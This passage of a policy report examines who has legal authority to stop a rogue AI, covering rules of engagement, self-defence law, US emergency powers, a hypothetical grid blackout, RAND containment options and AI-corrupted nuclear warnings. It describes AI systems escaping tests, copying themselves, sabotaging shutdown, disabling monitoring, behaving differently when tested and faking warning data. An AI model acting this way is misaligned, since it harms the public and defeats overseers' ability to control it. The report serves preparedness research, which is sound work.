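| A drone attacks a foreign tanker nearby | Warn the tanker, and fire if existing orders cover its defence | Firing if they do not |
| An intruder is in the ship's network | Isolate the network | Breaking into the intruder's computers |
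| Attacks have stopped, and the launch site is known | Stay ready to defend the ship | Striking the launch site in retaliation |
| The AI is running in a foreign data centre | Report it | Any attack on the data centre |

Senior leaders can also declare an enemy force hostile, after which American units may attack its members on sight. This works for an army whose vehicles a crew can recognise, but it would be hard to apply to a rogue AI, because the same model might be running on an attacking drone, a hospital's computers and the maintenance system of the crew's own ship. Rules for this threat would probably have to describe dangerous behaviour instead of naming an enemy.

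Ships from different countries may also have different rules for firing at the same drone. NATO leaves self-defence to national law, so a British frigate and an American destroyer in the same group might be allowed to fire at different times.

### Using force when nobody directs the AI

A state that wants to use force against another government must normally show that the government is responsible for the attack. Governments are responsible for attacks by their armed forces and by private groups acting under their instructions, direction or control. A government would probably be responsible for a military AI that it deployed and then lost control of, because states generally answer for their armed forces even when those forces exceed their orders. If an AI instead escaped from a private company's test, the company's government might have regulated the company badly, but it would not have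 launched the attack.

If no state is responsible, the right of self-defence becomes much less certain. Schmitt and Pakkam report that governments disagree about whether it covers attacks by non-state actors, such as terrorist groups. The Tallinn Manual's experts were also divided. Even governments that accept self-defence against non-state actors have had groups of people in mind, and there is no settled rule on whether an AI acting alone counts as one.

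One could argue that the right of self-defence should cover an attack by a rogue AI. The deaths in the Los Angeles attack would be no less serious because the attacker is software, and a state should not lose its right to protect people for that reason. The objection is that self-defence is an exception to a ban on force between states, and a missile aimed at an AI would still hit some country's territory. On this view, a rogue AI is more like a dangerous accident than an enemy.

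Other legal grounds do not depend on an armed attack. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* examines three of them alongside self-defence. Retorsion means taking unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats, which would have no effect on a rogue AI. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful steps that a victim takes to make a state stop breaking the law, so they are available only when a state is at fault.

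A state can plead necessity without showing who is responsible for the danger. The plea can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if that act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent threat and does not seriously damage another state's essential interests. It might cover breaking into a foreign server to delete a copy of the AI. It supports bombing the building that houses the server much less strongly, because many lawyers doubt that necessity can excuse any use of force.

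A commander would also have to choose a physical target. The AI is software, so force can only destroy the machines it controls, the computers it runs on, or the power and cables that supply them. Shooting down an attacking drone stops that drone, but destroying a data centre may achieve very little if copies of the AI are running in a hundred others. The commander would find it hard to justify a strike as necessary if it could not stop the attack.

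The data centre may also serve hospitals and banks. In an armed conflict, commanders may attack only military targets and must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. With no enemy force, it is unclear whether an armed conflict exists. If it does not, the stricter peacetime limits on killing would protect the engineers inside the building.

### What a victim owes the country that hosts the computers

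Suppose the AI attacking the destroyer is running in a data centre in a neutral country. The safest legal course is to tell that country's government and ask it to act. Local police or the data centre's owner might be able to cut the power within minutes, in which case a missile would be unnecessary and slower. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate other states' rights, so a government that has received good evidence of the attack has a duty to respond.

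The decision is harder when the host state refuses to help or cannot. *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (Terranova, 2023) considers how the "unwilling or unable" doctrine might apply to AI. The doctrine allows a victim state to use force on another state's territory without consent if a non-state actor there has carried out an armed attack and the host is unwilling or unable to deal with it. The United States accepts the doctrine, but it remains controversial because it exposes a country to foreign attack for something that country did not do.

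A fast-moving AI would make the doctrine harder to apply. The host government needs time to read the evidence, find the right computers and decide whether to trust the accusation. A victim under attack may feel that an hour is too long to wait, although Australia's health agency did not learn for 84 days that its systems had been breached. If the AI then moved to a second country, the victim would have to start again with another government.

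Another risk is that powerful states would apply the doctrine only to weaker ones. If an American company's runaway agent killed people in Australia, the Australian government would call Washington rather than bomb a data centre in Texas. If the computers running the agent were in a poorer country, Australia should treat that country the same way, and perhaps offer to send technicians.

A defender's own AI could also violate a host country's rights before any person has considered them. The Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* points out that automated defences may block or reroute traffic in ways that affect other countries, while the rules on sovereignty and attribution assume that an identifiable person intended the action. The US Army's limits on its network agents would therefore need to cover foreign computers as well as types of action, but an agent cannot always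 tell which country a server is in.

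## Stopping an AI that has spread through civilian networks

The computers running a hostile AI may also be in the victim's own country. If they are in a commercial data centre in Virginia, the US government needs no foreign government's consent to act, but an American admiral has no authority over the building, its owner or its power lines. Civilian officials and private companies lead the response to an attack on civilian infrastructure, and the armed forces help when asked.

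The president also has emergency powers over electricity and communications. Congress wrote them with wars, storms and saboteurs in mind, and it is unclear how far they cover an AI that nobody directs.

### What troops may do at home

The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *Defense Support of Civil Authorities* (2010). Military help normally starts with a written request from a civilian government, which must offer to repay the cost. The president or the defense secretary can also order it. Officials check each request against six criteria, including whether it is legal, whether it could involve lethal force, and whether it would leave the forces less ready for their main missions. Federal troops stay under military command, so a mayor who asks for their help cannot give them orders.

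A local commander can act sooner under the directive's "immediate response authority". If a civilian authority asks for help, conditions are serious and there is no time to get approval, the commander may use the people and equipment at hand to save lives, prevent suffering or limit great property damage. The commander must report this at once and decide within 72 hours of the request whether the help is still necessary. The authority does not lapse automatically after 72 hours.

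Under immediate response, a commander can lend a hospital a generator but cannot compel civilians to do anything, such as ordering a data centre's owner to switch off its computers. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 also makes it a crime to use federal troops to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. The best-known exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president send troops to suppress rebellion or serious disorder.

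Commanders have a narrow emergency authority to act temporarily against a large, unexpected civil disturbance if local authorities have lost control and they cannot get the president's authorisation in time. An AI in a power station's computers is not itself a civil disturbance, although a long blackout might lead to one.

The National Guard has more freedom because it normally answers to a state's governor. The Posse Comitatus Act does not cover Guard members under state command, so they can protect substations, direct traffic and make arrests if state law allows. They lose that freedom if the president calls them into federal service.

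The directive also requires the defense secretary to approve any military drone flight in support of civilian authorities, apart from some search and rescue missions, and it forbids using armed drones for such support. A base commander therefore could not send an armed drone to shoot down hijacked delivery drones over a city, even if the mayor asked.

### Emergency powers over electricity and communications

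Four provisions matter most in a blackout.

| Law | Who can act, and when | What they can order | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | The energy secretary, after the president identifies a grid security emergency in writing | Steps to protect or restore the grid | 15 days, renewable with a new presidential finding |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | The energy secretary, in a war or an electricity emergency | Generating and delivering power, and connecting facilities | 90 days if the order conflicts with environmental law, renewable |
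| Communications Act, section 706(c) | The president, after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency | Closing or taking over radio stations | None fixed |
| Communications Act, section 706(d) | The president, after proclaiming a war or a threat of war | Closing or taking over wire facilities | Six months after the war or threat ends, or sooner if Congress decides |

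Section 215A, which the US Congress created in the *FAST Act* (2015), fits a cyberattack best. It covers physical attacks, solar storms and any "malicious act using electronic communication" that disrupts the grid or is about to. An attack by a foreign state's AI clearly qualifies. But if an AI escaped from a company's test, a lawyer could argue that nobody acted maliciously. The energy secretary would probably issue the order anyway, but a power company told to black out a city might hesitate.

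An order under section 215A must also serve the reliability of the grid. It can bind companies that use critical parts of the grid as well as those that own them, so it might apply to a large data centre from which an AI was attacking power stations. If the AI was attacking hospitals instead, the section would give the secretary no grounds to act.

Section 202(c) doesn't require a malicious act, and the Energy Department has recently used it more broadly than before. Klass and Owen (2026), in *The President and the Power Grid*, describe how the department ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open in May 2025, a week before it was due to retire. It was the department's first such order without a request from a utility, a state or a grid operator. State and federal regulators had already concluded that the region did not need the plant.

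The department has also used the section to move data centres onto their own generators. *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Secure Texas Grid* (2026) announced in January that the Texas grid operator could call on backup generation at data centres during a winter storm. A June order applied to data centres in 13 eastern states and Washington, but exempted services such as air traffic control and water treatment, according to BGR's *Heatwaves Push US To Use Emergency Energy Backups* (2026). This was meant to free electricity for other customers while the computers kept running. The same generators would keep an AI running if officials cut only the mains supply.

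The president has wide power over communications, but the US Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications* sets different conditions for radio and wire. A national emergency is enough for the president to close mobile phone masts and satellite ground stations. The president can close cable facilities, which carry most internet traffic, only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) oversimplifies this by describing one set of powers for wartime or a national emergency.

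If no state directed the AI, it would be hard to say who the war was with. The president could proclaim a threat of war before knowing who was responsible, but China and Russia might then think the United States was preparing to attack them. The penalties are also weak, since a company that defies an order usually risks a fine of no more than $5,000.

### Who can switch off a company's model

No federal official has a clear general power to order an AI company to shut down a model. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reported in October that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI.

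The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict, slow or shut down a powerful model. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists triggers that include an AI sabotaging a shutdown instruction, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage without anyone intending it. The company, not the department, would carry out the order.

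The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers only models that companies offer to outside customers, and it excludes incidents during structured tests. So it might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model under test. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a second bill, the Frontier Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk".

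In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against an intrusion. He is probably right about an attack that lasts minutes, but a blackout that lasts days could leave time to use the law. A bigger weakness is that a company can switch off only the computers it controls, so an order to the AI's maker won't stop any copies the AI has made on other people's machines.

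For now, state governors may have the broadest powers. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* notes that many state laws count any "man-made" event that threatens life or property as a disaster, and let the governor commandeer private property in response. A governor could perhaps use such a law to seize a data centre. The Institute wants emergency powers to have objective triggers and limits on scope and duration, because a governor could use the same vague wording against an AI company that had done nothing dangerous.

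### The first 72 hours of a blackout

Suppose an AI has broken into the control systems of several power companies. At 6 a.m. on a cold Monday it opens circuit breakers across four states, and ten million people lose electricity. Some copies of the AI are on the power companies' computers, and others are in a commercial data centre in a fifth state, which still has power.

For the first few hours, control-room staff at the power companies and regional grid operators are in charge. They probably suspect a fault, and they can disconnect lines and send crews to work switches by hand without asking the government. The commander of a naval base in the region starts the generators and can disconnect the base's network from outside networks, but has no authority over the power company's network.

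By noon a hospital's generator has failed. The mayor asks the base for another, and the commander can send one under immediate response authority. The power company then asks to borrow the base's network specialists. Whether the commander can send them is less clear, because the authority depends on a request from a civilian government and the company is private. Even if the mayor makes the request, the commander has to judge whether searching a company's computers for an intruder counts as limiting property damage. If the phones still worked, a cautious commander would ask headquarters first.

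That afternoon the four governors declare emergencies and call out the Guard, which creates four separate commands. Any federal troops who arrive will form a fifth. The president and a governor can agree on a dual-status commander, one officer who leads both state and federal troops but receives orders through two chains of command. If the president and governor want the same engineers in different places, the officer has to refer the dispute back to them.

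On Tuesday morning investigators find the intruder's code. A 2016 presidential directive gave the FBI the lead in finding the culprit and the Department of Homeland Security the lead in helping the owners recover. The president signs a finding that there is a grid security emergency. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018), the energy secretary normally gets advice from an internal council and consults the industry before issuing an emergency order. The secretary also consults Canada and Mexico if time allows, but may skip all of these steps.

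The secretary orders the power companies to disconnect their control systems from the internet and work by hand. *Resilience for Grid Security Emergencies*, a 2018 Johns Hopkins study, points out that the law applies when an attack is "imminent", so the order can also cover neighbouring regions that the AI has not yet attacked.

On Tuesday evening the FBI traces other copies to the data centre. The quickest solution is for the owner to switch off the affected machines. Suppose the owner refuses because hospitals use the same computers. The officials then have several doubtful options:

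- The FBI can ask a judge for a warrant. In 2021 it used one to remove malicious code from hundreds of private computers. Shutting down a whole data centre would be a much larger step.
- The energy secretary can argue that the data centre is a user of critical electric infrastructure and that disconnecting it protects the grid.
- The governor of the fifth state can declare an emergency, although nothing has yet gone wrong there.
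- The president can proclaim a threat of war and close the cables that serve the building, without knowing whether any country is involved.

The defense secretary can offer specialists but cannot compel a network's owner to cooperate. Legal debate over these options could easily take up Wednesday, while the AI made more copies of itself.

By 6 a.m. on Thursday the blackout has lasted 72 hours. Around midday the base commander must decide whether the hospital still needs the generator. If looting has begun, police and the Guard deal with it first, and federal troops normally need the president's authorisation to join them. The energy secretary's order remains in force for almost two more weeks.

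Power companies will be under pressure to reconnect everything. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. An AI could leave dormant copies on other devices, and reconnecting the control systems before those copies are found could restart the blackout.

### How China's powers differ

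A Chinese province would have fewer disputes about authority. The state owns the main power and telecommunications companies, and the Cybersecurity Law lets the government restrict communications in a chosen region with the approval of the State Council, the country's cabinet. Chinese military units must help in an urgent disaster if the local government asks. Under regulations from 2005, they must also act if they discover the danger themselves, and report to their superiors, whereas an American commander using immediate response authority has to wait for a request.

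China also lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics in its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The listing shows official concern but is not evidence that anyone has rehearsed a response.

Clear authority to disconnect a region also makes abuse easier. After riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, the Chinese government cut most of the region's internet access for about ten months.

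### RAND's study of preparedness

Legal authority is of little use if nobody recognises the emergency. In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined what would happen if human oversight failed to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. They found gaps at each stage of the response.

Governments and companies do not agree on which abilities or warning signs matter. Detection relies mainly on AI developers testing and monitoring their own models, with little outside checking. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. Companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. In the blackout, a company might have noticed strange behaviour on Sunday without having any rule that required it to call anyone.

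Containment is the least certain stage. Firewalls and malware detectors are essential but may not be enough, especially if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition of loss of control, rapid and flexible containment measures, regular exercises, and protection for employees who report problems. They also suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents.

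The Kill Switch Act would supply some of the missing thresholds, but its threshold of ten deaths is a poor early warning. Its triggers based on conduct, such as an AI disabling its monitoring, could be met sooner. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan also left open questions about who has the authority to respond, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute.

Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges, to stop AI systems that get out of control by accident, for example by reacting to one another too fast for people to follow. An AI that resists being stopped needs a planned series of increasingly drastic steps, from isolating a few machines to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, power. Cutting power could kill people who depend on medical equipment. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to strengthen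 food, medicine and power supplies beforehand, which would also make leaders more willing to order a shutdown in time.

### Three last resorts

Local measures might fail against an AI with copies all over the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers three measures with global reach that the United States might take alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumes an AI so dangerous that it threatens humanity or the survival of the government.

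The first option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates sudden voltages in wires and can burn out attached electronics. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire. A windowless building with metal walls would cut the field to a tenth, leaving about 50 volts across the same wire. Data centres may therefore survive better than the power grid around them.

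One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

The pulses could destroy power grids, telecommunications and computers that people would need to survive and to fight the AI, while shielded robots kept working. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and fire back. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, and that officials who know where the AI is running would do better to cut the power there.

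The second option is to shut down the internet, which would stop copies of the AI from coordinating or spreading. Vermeer examines three ways to do it:

- **Routing:** Networks constantly tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest providers withdrew these announcements, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of those providers are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes.
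- **Names:** Thirteen root servers support the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, and nine of those have their headquarters in the United States. If all the servers stopped, stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day. After that people would struggle to find websites, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
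- **Physical connections:** Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points, where networks meet, along with important groups of undersea cables, would probably disrupt most traffic. However, there are more than 1,000 exchange points, as well as private cables and satellites, so some routes would survive.

Any of these could disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control, industrial equipment and military operations. The AI would also remain on the machines it already occupied, and people would have to search for it there without the internet.

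The third option is to send specialised AI against the rogue one. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto the same machines and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI and delete it. Both would do less damage than the other options, though the vermin would also take computing power from hospitals and businesses that use the same machines. Vermeer thinks this option is more likely to work than the others, but calls it highly speculative.

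The new AI would be hard to control. People could build an off switch into the vermin, but the rogue AI might find and use it. Strict limits might cause a hunter to lose to an opponent that has none, but without them the hunter could become a second rogue AI. The hunter's main advantage is that governments could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered devices.

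The Hugging Face break-in, which came after the paper, makes the hunter's hacking ability more plausible. It also shows why an officer should be wary of releasing a similar AI on purpose.

Vermeer suggests that leaders could combine the options, starting with specialised AI, then restricting the internet, and using nuclear explosions only if all else failed. They would need to choose the order carefully, because an internet shutdown could also cut the specialised AI off from machines it had not yet reached.

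The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as dividing networks or cutting power to particular data centres, though Vermeer considers them likely to be critical. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise also asked for targeted shutdowns. These could work while the AI was still in a few places, but officials would need to decide beforehand who could order them, and the data centre's owner would need to know whose orders to follow.

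## Nuclear decisions when warning data cannot be trusted

A hostile AI could start a nuclear war without controlling any weapons, by persuading a government that enemy missiles were already on their way. Its success would depend on nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, communications, people and procedures through which a government orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the American network includes about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Officers caught several false warnings during the Cold War, but those were accidents, and nobody was trying to make the evidence look consistent.

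### From a satellite to a launch crew

American satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars track missiles once they rise above the horizon. Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, use this data to judge whether an attack is real. If it seems real, the president joins an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other advisers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

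The president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and neither advisers nor Congress has to agree. Senator Bob Corker, opening a hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017), said that no general, admiral or defense secretary has the authority to order nuclear use. The president gives the order by reading out a code that proves who is speaking. The Pentagon then sends a short coded message to crews in missile bases, submarines and bombers, who compare it with codes they already hold.

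Officers therefore have the most influence before the president gives the order. Those at NORAD can say that the warning data look wrong, and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, can advise the president to wait. A missile crew can check the order's code but not the warning that led to it. Gen. John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2017 that he would tell a president if an order was illegal, but an order to retaliate against missiles that don't exist may look lawful.

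The table shows a possible timeline for a missile's flight of about 30 minutes from Russia to a missile base in the United States. The times are rough estimates.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Satellites detect the missile's engines |
| 2–5 | NORAD officers judge whether the launch is real |
| 5–9 | The conference assembles, and the president hears about the attack and the options |
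| 9–20 | The president decides |
| 20–23 | The president authenticates the order, and the Pentagon sends it |
| 23–27 | Crews check the order and launch |
| 27–30 | The American missiles get clear before the enemy warhead arrives |

In this timeline, the president has 11 minutes to decide, and the other steps take 19. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 15 minutes, which would leave no time for a decision unless the other steps were faster. Radar confirmation may not come until about ten minutes after launch, when the president is already weighing what to do.

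This deadline matters only if the president wants to fire the land-based missiles before the attack destroys them, because submarines at sea would survive. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* notes that nothing requires a president to launch on warning, although the system prioritizes speed once the president decides. A president who waited could lose hundreds of missiles and perhaps the ability to give orders, but could avoid starting a war over a computer error.

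### Corrupting the picture without touching a weapon

A hostile AI might interfere at several points between the satellite and the president. It could add false missiles to the sensor data or hide real ones. It could also change what people read about the data without touching the data itself, for example by dropping the word "unconfirmed" from a summary. Or it could delay the warning. A five-minute delay would cut the president's time to decide from 11 minutes to six. No public evidence shows that an AI has entered any country's nuclear warning system.

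An AI could also mislead officers by accident. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that AI decision aids may hallucinate in a crisis, as the chatbot did about the Chinese ship's cargo. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical chain of errors. One AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike from an exercise, a second turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third uses the briefing to recommend an urgent response. The exercise label is lost along the way, so the officer sees three reports that agree without knowing that they all describe the same fictional strike.

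Exercises of this kind are common. All 32 NATO members and about 8,000 people took part in one that ended in October 2026. NATO has begun using AI to write exercise material, but neither NATO nor the US Army has reported fictional data leaking out of an exercise through an AI. Eurasia Review recommends that every summary and copy keep the exercise label, and that training software have no permission to send real orders.

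The layout of a network also affects the risk of nuclear use. Schneider (2026), a political scientist at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, argues that highly centralised nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complex and entangled networks make accidental or inadvertent use more likely. A hub that every message passes through is efficient, but a government that expects to lose it may feel pressure to act first. Entangled networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces. For example, the satellites that would detect a Russian nuclear attack also detect shorter-range missiles in a conventional war.

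Suppose a rogue AI spreads through a network that warns American ships in the Persian Gulf about Iranian missiles, and disables part of the satellite system on the way. Officers in Colorado might think that Russia was blinding them before a nuclear strike, even if the AI's goals had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy, listed attacks on warning and command systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead to a nuclear response.

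Schneider also warns about cyberattacks that exploit trust. Officers who no longer trust their screens might dismiss a real attack. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* argues that people underestimate how much attacks on nuclear command could confuse decisions and break down the organisations that make them.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, a recorded missile attack meant for an exercise went out from NORAD as a live warning. Air-defence fighters took off in response. Staff checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. According to an American diplomatic account from the time, cited by Eurasia Review, checks exposed the error in less than six minutes and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert level. The Air Force later built a separate site for testing software to keep test data out of the live system.

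Seven months later, on 3 June 1980, screens at American command posts began to show missiles in rapidly changing numbers. NORAD's computers constantly sent test messages to check that their links worked. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A faulty chip worth less than a dollar had started to replace some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers grew suspicious because different headquarters had different numbers and the sensors showed no attack. The fault came back on 6 June, and engineers then traced it to the chip.

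The third alarm occurred in the Soviet Union shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lt. Col. Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a warning centre south of Moscow when a satellite warning system indicated the launch of one American missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm before radar could confirm or rule out an attack, though he said afterwards that he had been far from certain. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable. Investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

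No single check would have caught all three errors. Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles would have failed in 1979, because the false warning came from an exercise, and a good exercise simulates a believable attack. Checking the satellite data exposed the two American errors, but it would have made things worse in 1983 because the satellites were the source of the mistake.

| Alarm | Where the error began | What exposed it | What a deliberate deception would also need |
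|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Exercise data sent as a real warning | The sensors showed no missiles | Sensor data that matched the warning |
| 1980 | A chip in the message system | The screens disagreed, and the sensors showed no attack | The same numbers everywhere, and matching sensor data |
| 1983 | Satellites misread sunlight | Five missiles seemed too few, and radar then found none | A believable attack, and matching radar data |

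Matching everything would be much harder than causing one error. The last column therefore gives reason to trust systems whose sensors are truly separate, and to worry about any plan to pass all their data through the same AI.

### What survived errors can prove

The three alarms show that people and independent sensors can stop a false warning, but they provide very little evidence of how often this will work. Suppose each such alarm had a 63% chance of leading to a nuclear launch. The chance of three in a row passing without a launch would be 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 5%, so three harmless alarms are barely enough to rule out even a risk that high. By the same reasoning, 100 harmless alarms would be barely enough to rule out a 3% risk per alarm.

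The alarms are also not a fair sample for that calculation, because few historians would have survived to record one that led to nuclear war. Anyone able to study the record will find that every false alarm ended safely, whether because of good systems or luck. The record may also be missing harmless cases, since governments keep many of them secret.

These cases are more useful for showing how each false alarm was caught. In 1979 and 1980, several officers could check the warnings against separate data, so the outcome did not depend on one person's courage. In 1983 much more depended on Petrov. Another officer might have reported the warning as genuine, though more senior people would still have had to decide whether to launch.

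Political tension could have changed the outcome. As with the ship's intrusion detector, an alarm is more convincing to people who already expect an attack. Six weeks after Petrov's decision, NATO held a command exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet forces took unusual steps to prepare for war. A later American intelligence review concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared a real attack. A false alarm that week would have reached people who were more nervous, and an attacker can time a false alarm for such a period.

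### When players can hack the other side's nuclear forces

Games are a slightly better way than history to explore whether leaders would use nuclear weapons because they feared a cyberattack. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a crisis game with 580 players in 115 teams, in the United States and several other countries. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country, with roles such as head of state and defence minister. About 71% of the players were American, and 16% described themselves as nuclear experts.

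In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour takes over a disputed region and threatens to defend it with nuclear weapons. In the second, the neighbour invades and is considering a nuclear first strike. The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. Teams in one group were told they could hack the neighbour's nuclear command system, which would probably stop the neighbour from launching for an unknown length of time. Teams in another were told the neighbour could do the same to them. The third group was told both things, and the fourth neither.

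| What the team was told | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the hack, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can hack them, and they can't hack us | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Each side can hack the other | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| They can hack us, and we can't hack them | 28% | Had no hack | 0% |
| Neither side can hack the other | 28% | Had no hack | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9% of teams did, and all of them had a way to hack the enemy. If the four groups were about equal in size, that was around nine teams. If having that option made no difference, the chance of all nine coming from the half of teams that had it would be about 1 in 500. The gap between 21% and 11% is much less reliable because it amounts to about three teams.

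Being vulnerable to hacking mostly made players cautious. Among those who could be hacked but could not hack back, 60% said this made them more restrained about nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 48% said so in the second. Several doubted that their own missiles would launch. This restraint contradicts a common argument that a country will strike early if it fears losing control of its weapons.

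Players' confidence in their own hack seems to have been more dangerous than their fear of the enemy's. Teams with the hack often planned to use it first and then destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces with aircraft or ships. Both sides' hacks came with the same warnings about uncertainty, but players tended to trust their own and play down the enemy's. In the second scenario, just over 30% of the teams without a hack still included one in their plans, which also weakens the objection that players used the hack only because the organisers gave it to them.

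AI models that are good at hacking could give more governments this kind of confidence. Merely knowing that a rival has advanced AI may matter less, since it had no observable effect on players' strategy in the 2023 CSIS crisis games.

The Schneider game differs from a false warning in two major ways. The hack could stop a launch but could not fake an incoming attack, so the game did not test how people respond when a screen shows missiles that may not exist. The players also faced no live opponent and saw no results from their choices. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the hack more effective than a real one would probably be, and most of the players had never held the jobs they were playing. The percentages are evidence about what tempts people, not forecasts.

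### Giving launch authority to commanders or machines

Some vulnerable teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by delegating launch authority. One let lower-level commanders launch after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell the enemy so. Others proposed automatic retaliation. Schneider and colleagues say that many teams turned to delegation or automation, but give no count.

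Governments delegate the authority to launch nuclear weapons in case an attack kills their leaders. If one missile could kill everyone with that authority, an enemy might think it could win by striking first. In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower gave a few senior commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or means to reach him. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government. A captain opens the letter only after concluding that Britain's leaders are gone, which takes more than one missed message.

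Each additional person with authority to launch adds a chance of error. Suppose ten commanders can each launch alone, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding in a crisis that the conditions for launch have been met. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one launches by mistake is about 9.6%. Requiring two commanders to agree would greatly reduce the risk, but only if they had separate information.

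The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s to make sure it could retaliate. By most accounts, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. It would then check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and test whether it could still reach the high command. If it detected explosions and got no answer, authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could fire rockets that broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles. Accounts differ on whether it could ever work without those officers. The head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

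A serious argument for Perimeter is that leaders have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning if they know retaliation will follow even if an attack kills the whole government. That could prevent a nuclear war during a false alarm like Petrov's. But the system also treats a loss of communication as evidence that the leaders are dead, and an attacker can cut communications. American naval rules avoid this problem for ordinary command by keeping an admiral in command when the radios fail. An AI that cut Perimeter's links would still need to fake evidence of nuclear explosions. The officers in the bunker might still refuse to launch, which makes the human part of the system an important safeguard.

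A law North Korea adopted in September 2022 calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack by hostile forces endangers its nuclear command system. Nobody outside the country knows whether it has any means of launching such a strike automatically. If the law were followed literally, an AI that damaged the command system could trigger a strike on a country that had no part in the attack.

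The case for delegating launch decisions is weak for the United States. If the president dies, authority passes to the vice-president and then down a long list of successors, and airborne command posts can carry orders when those on the ground fail. Submarines also do not have to launch immediately. The case is stronger for a country with few weapons and one leader, but such a country probably also has fewer sensors for detecting a false warning.

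Schneider and colleagues recommend making the network harder to disable by giving it fewer central hubs and more routes between the people who control the weapons. An attacker would then be less sure that a hack would work, and in their game uncertainty encouraged restraint. Schneider's later warning about complexity is a reason to add routes carefully, because officers would have to understand each one minutes into an attack.

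### Rules on AI and launch decisions

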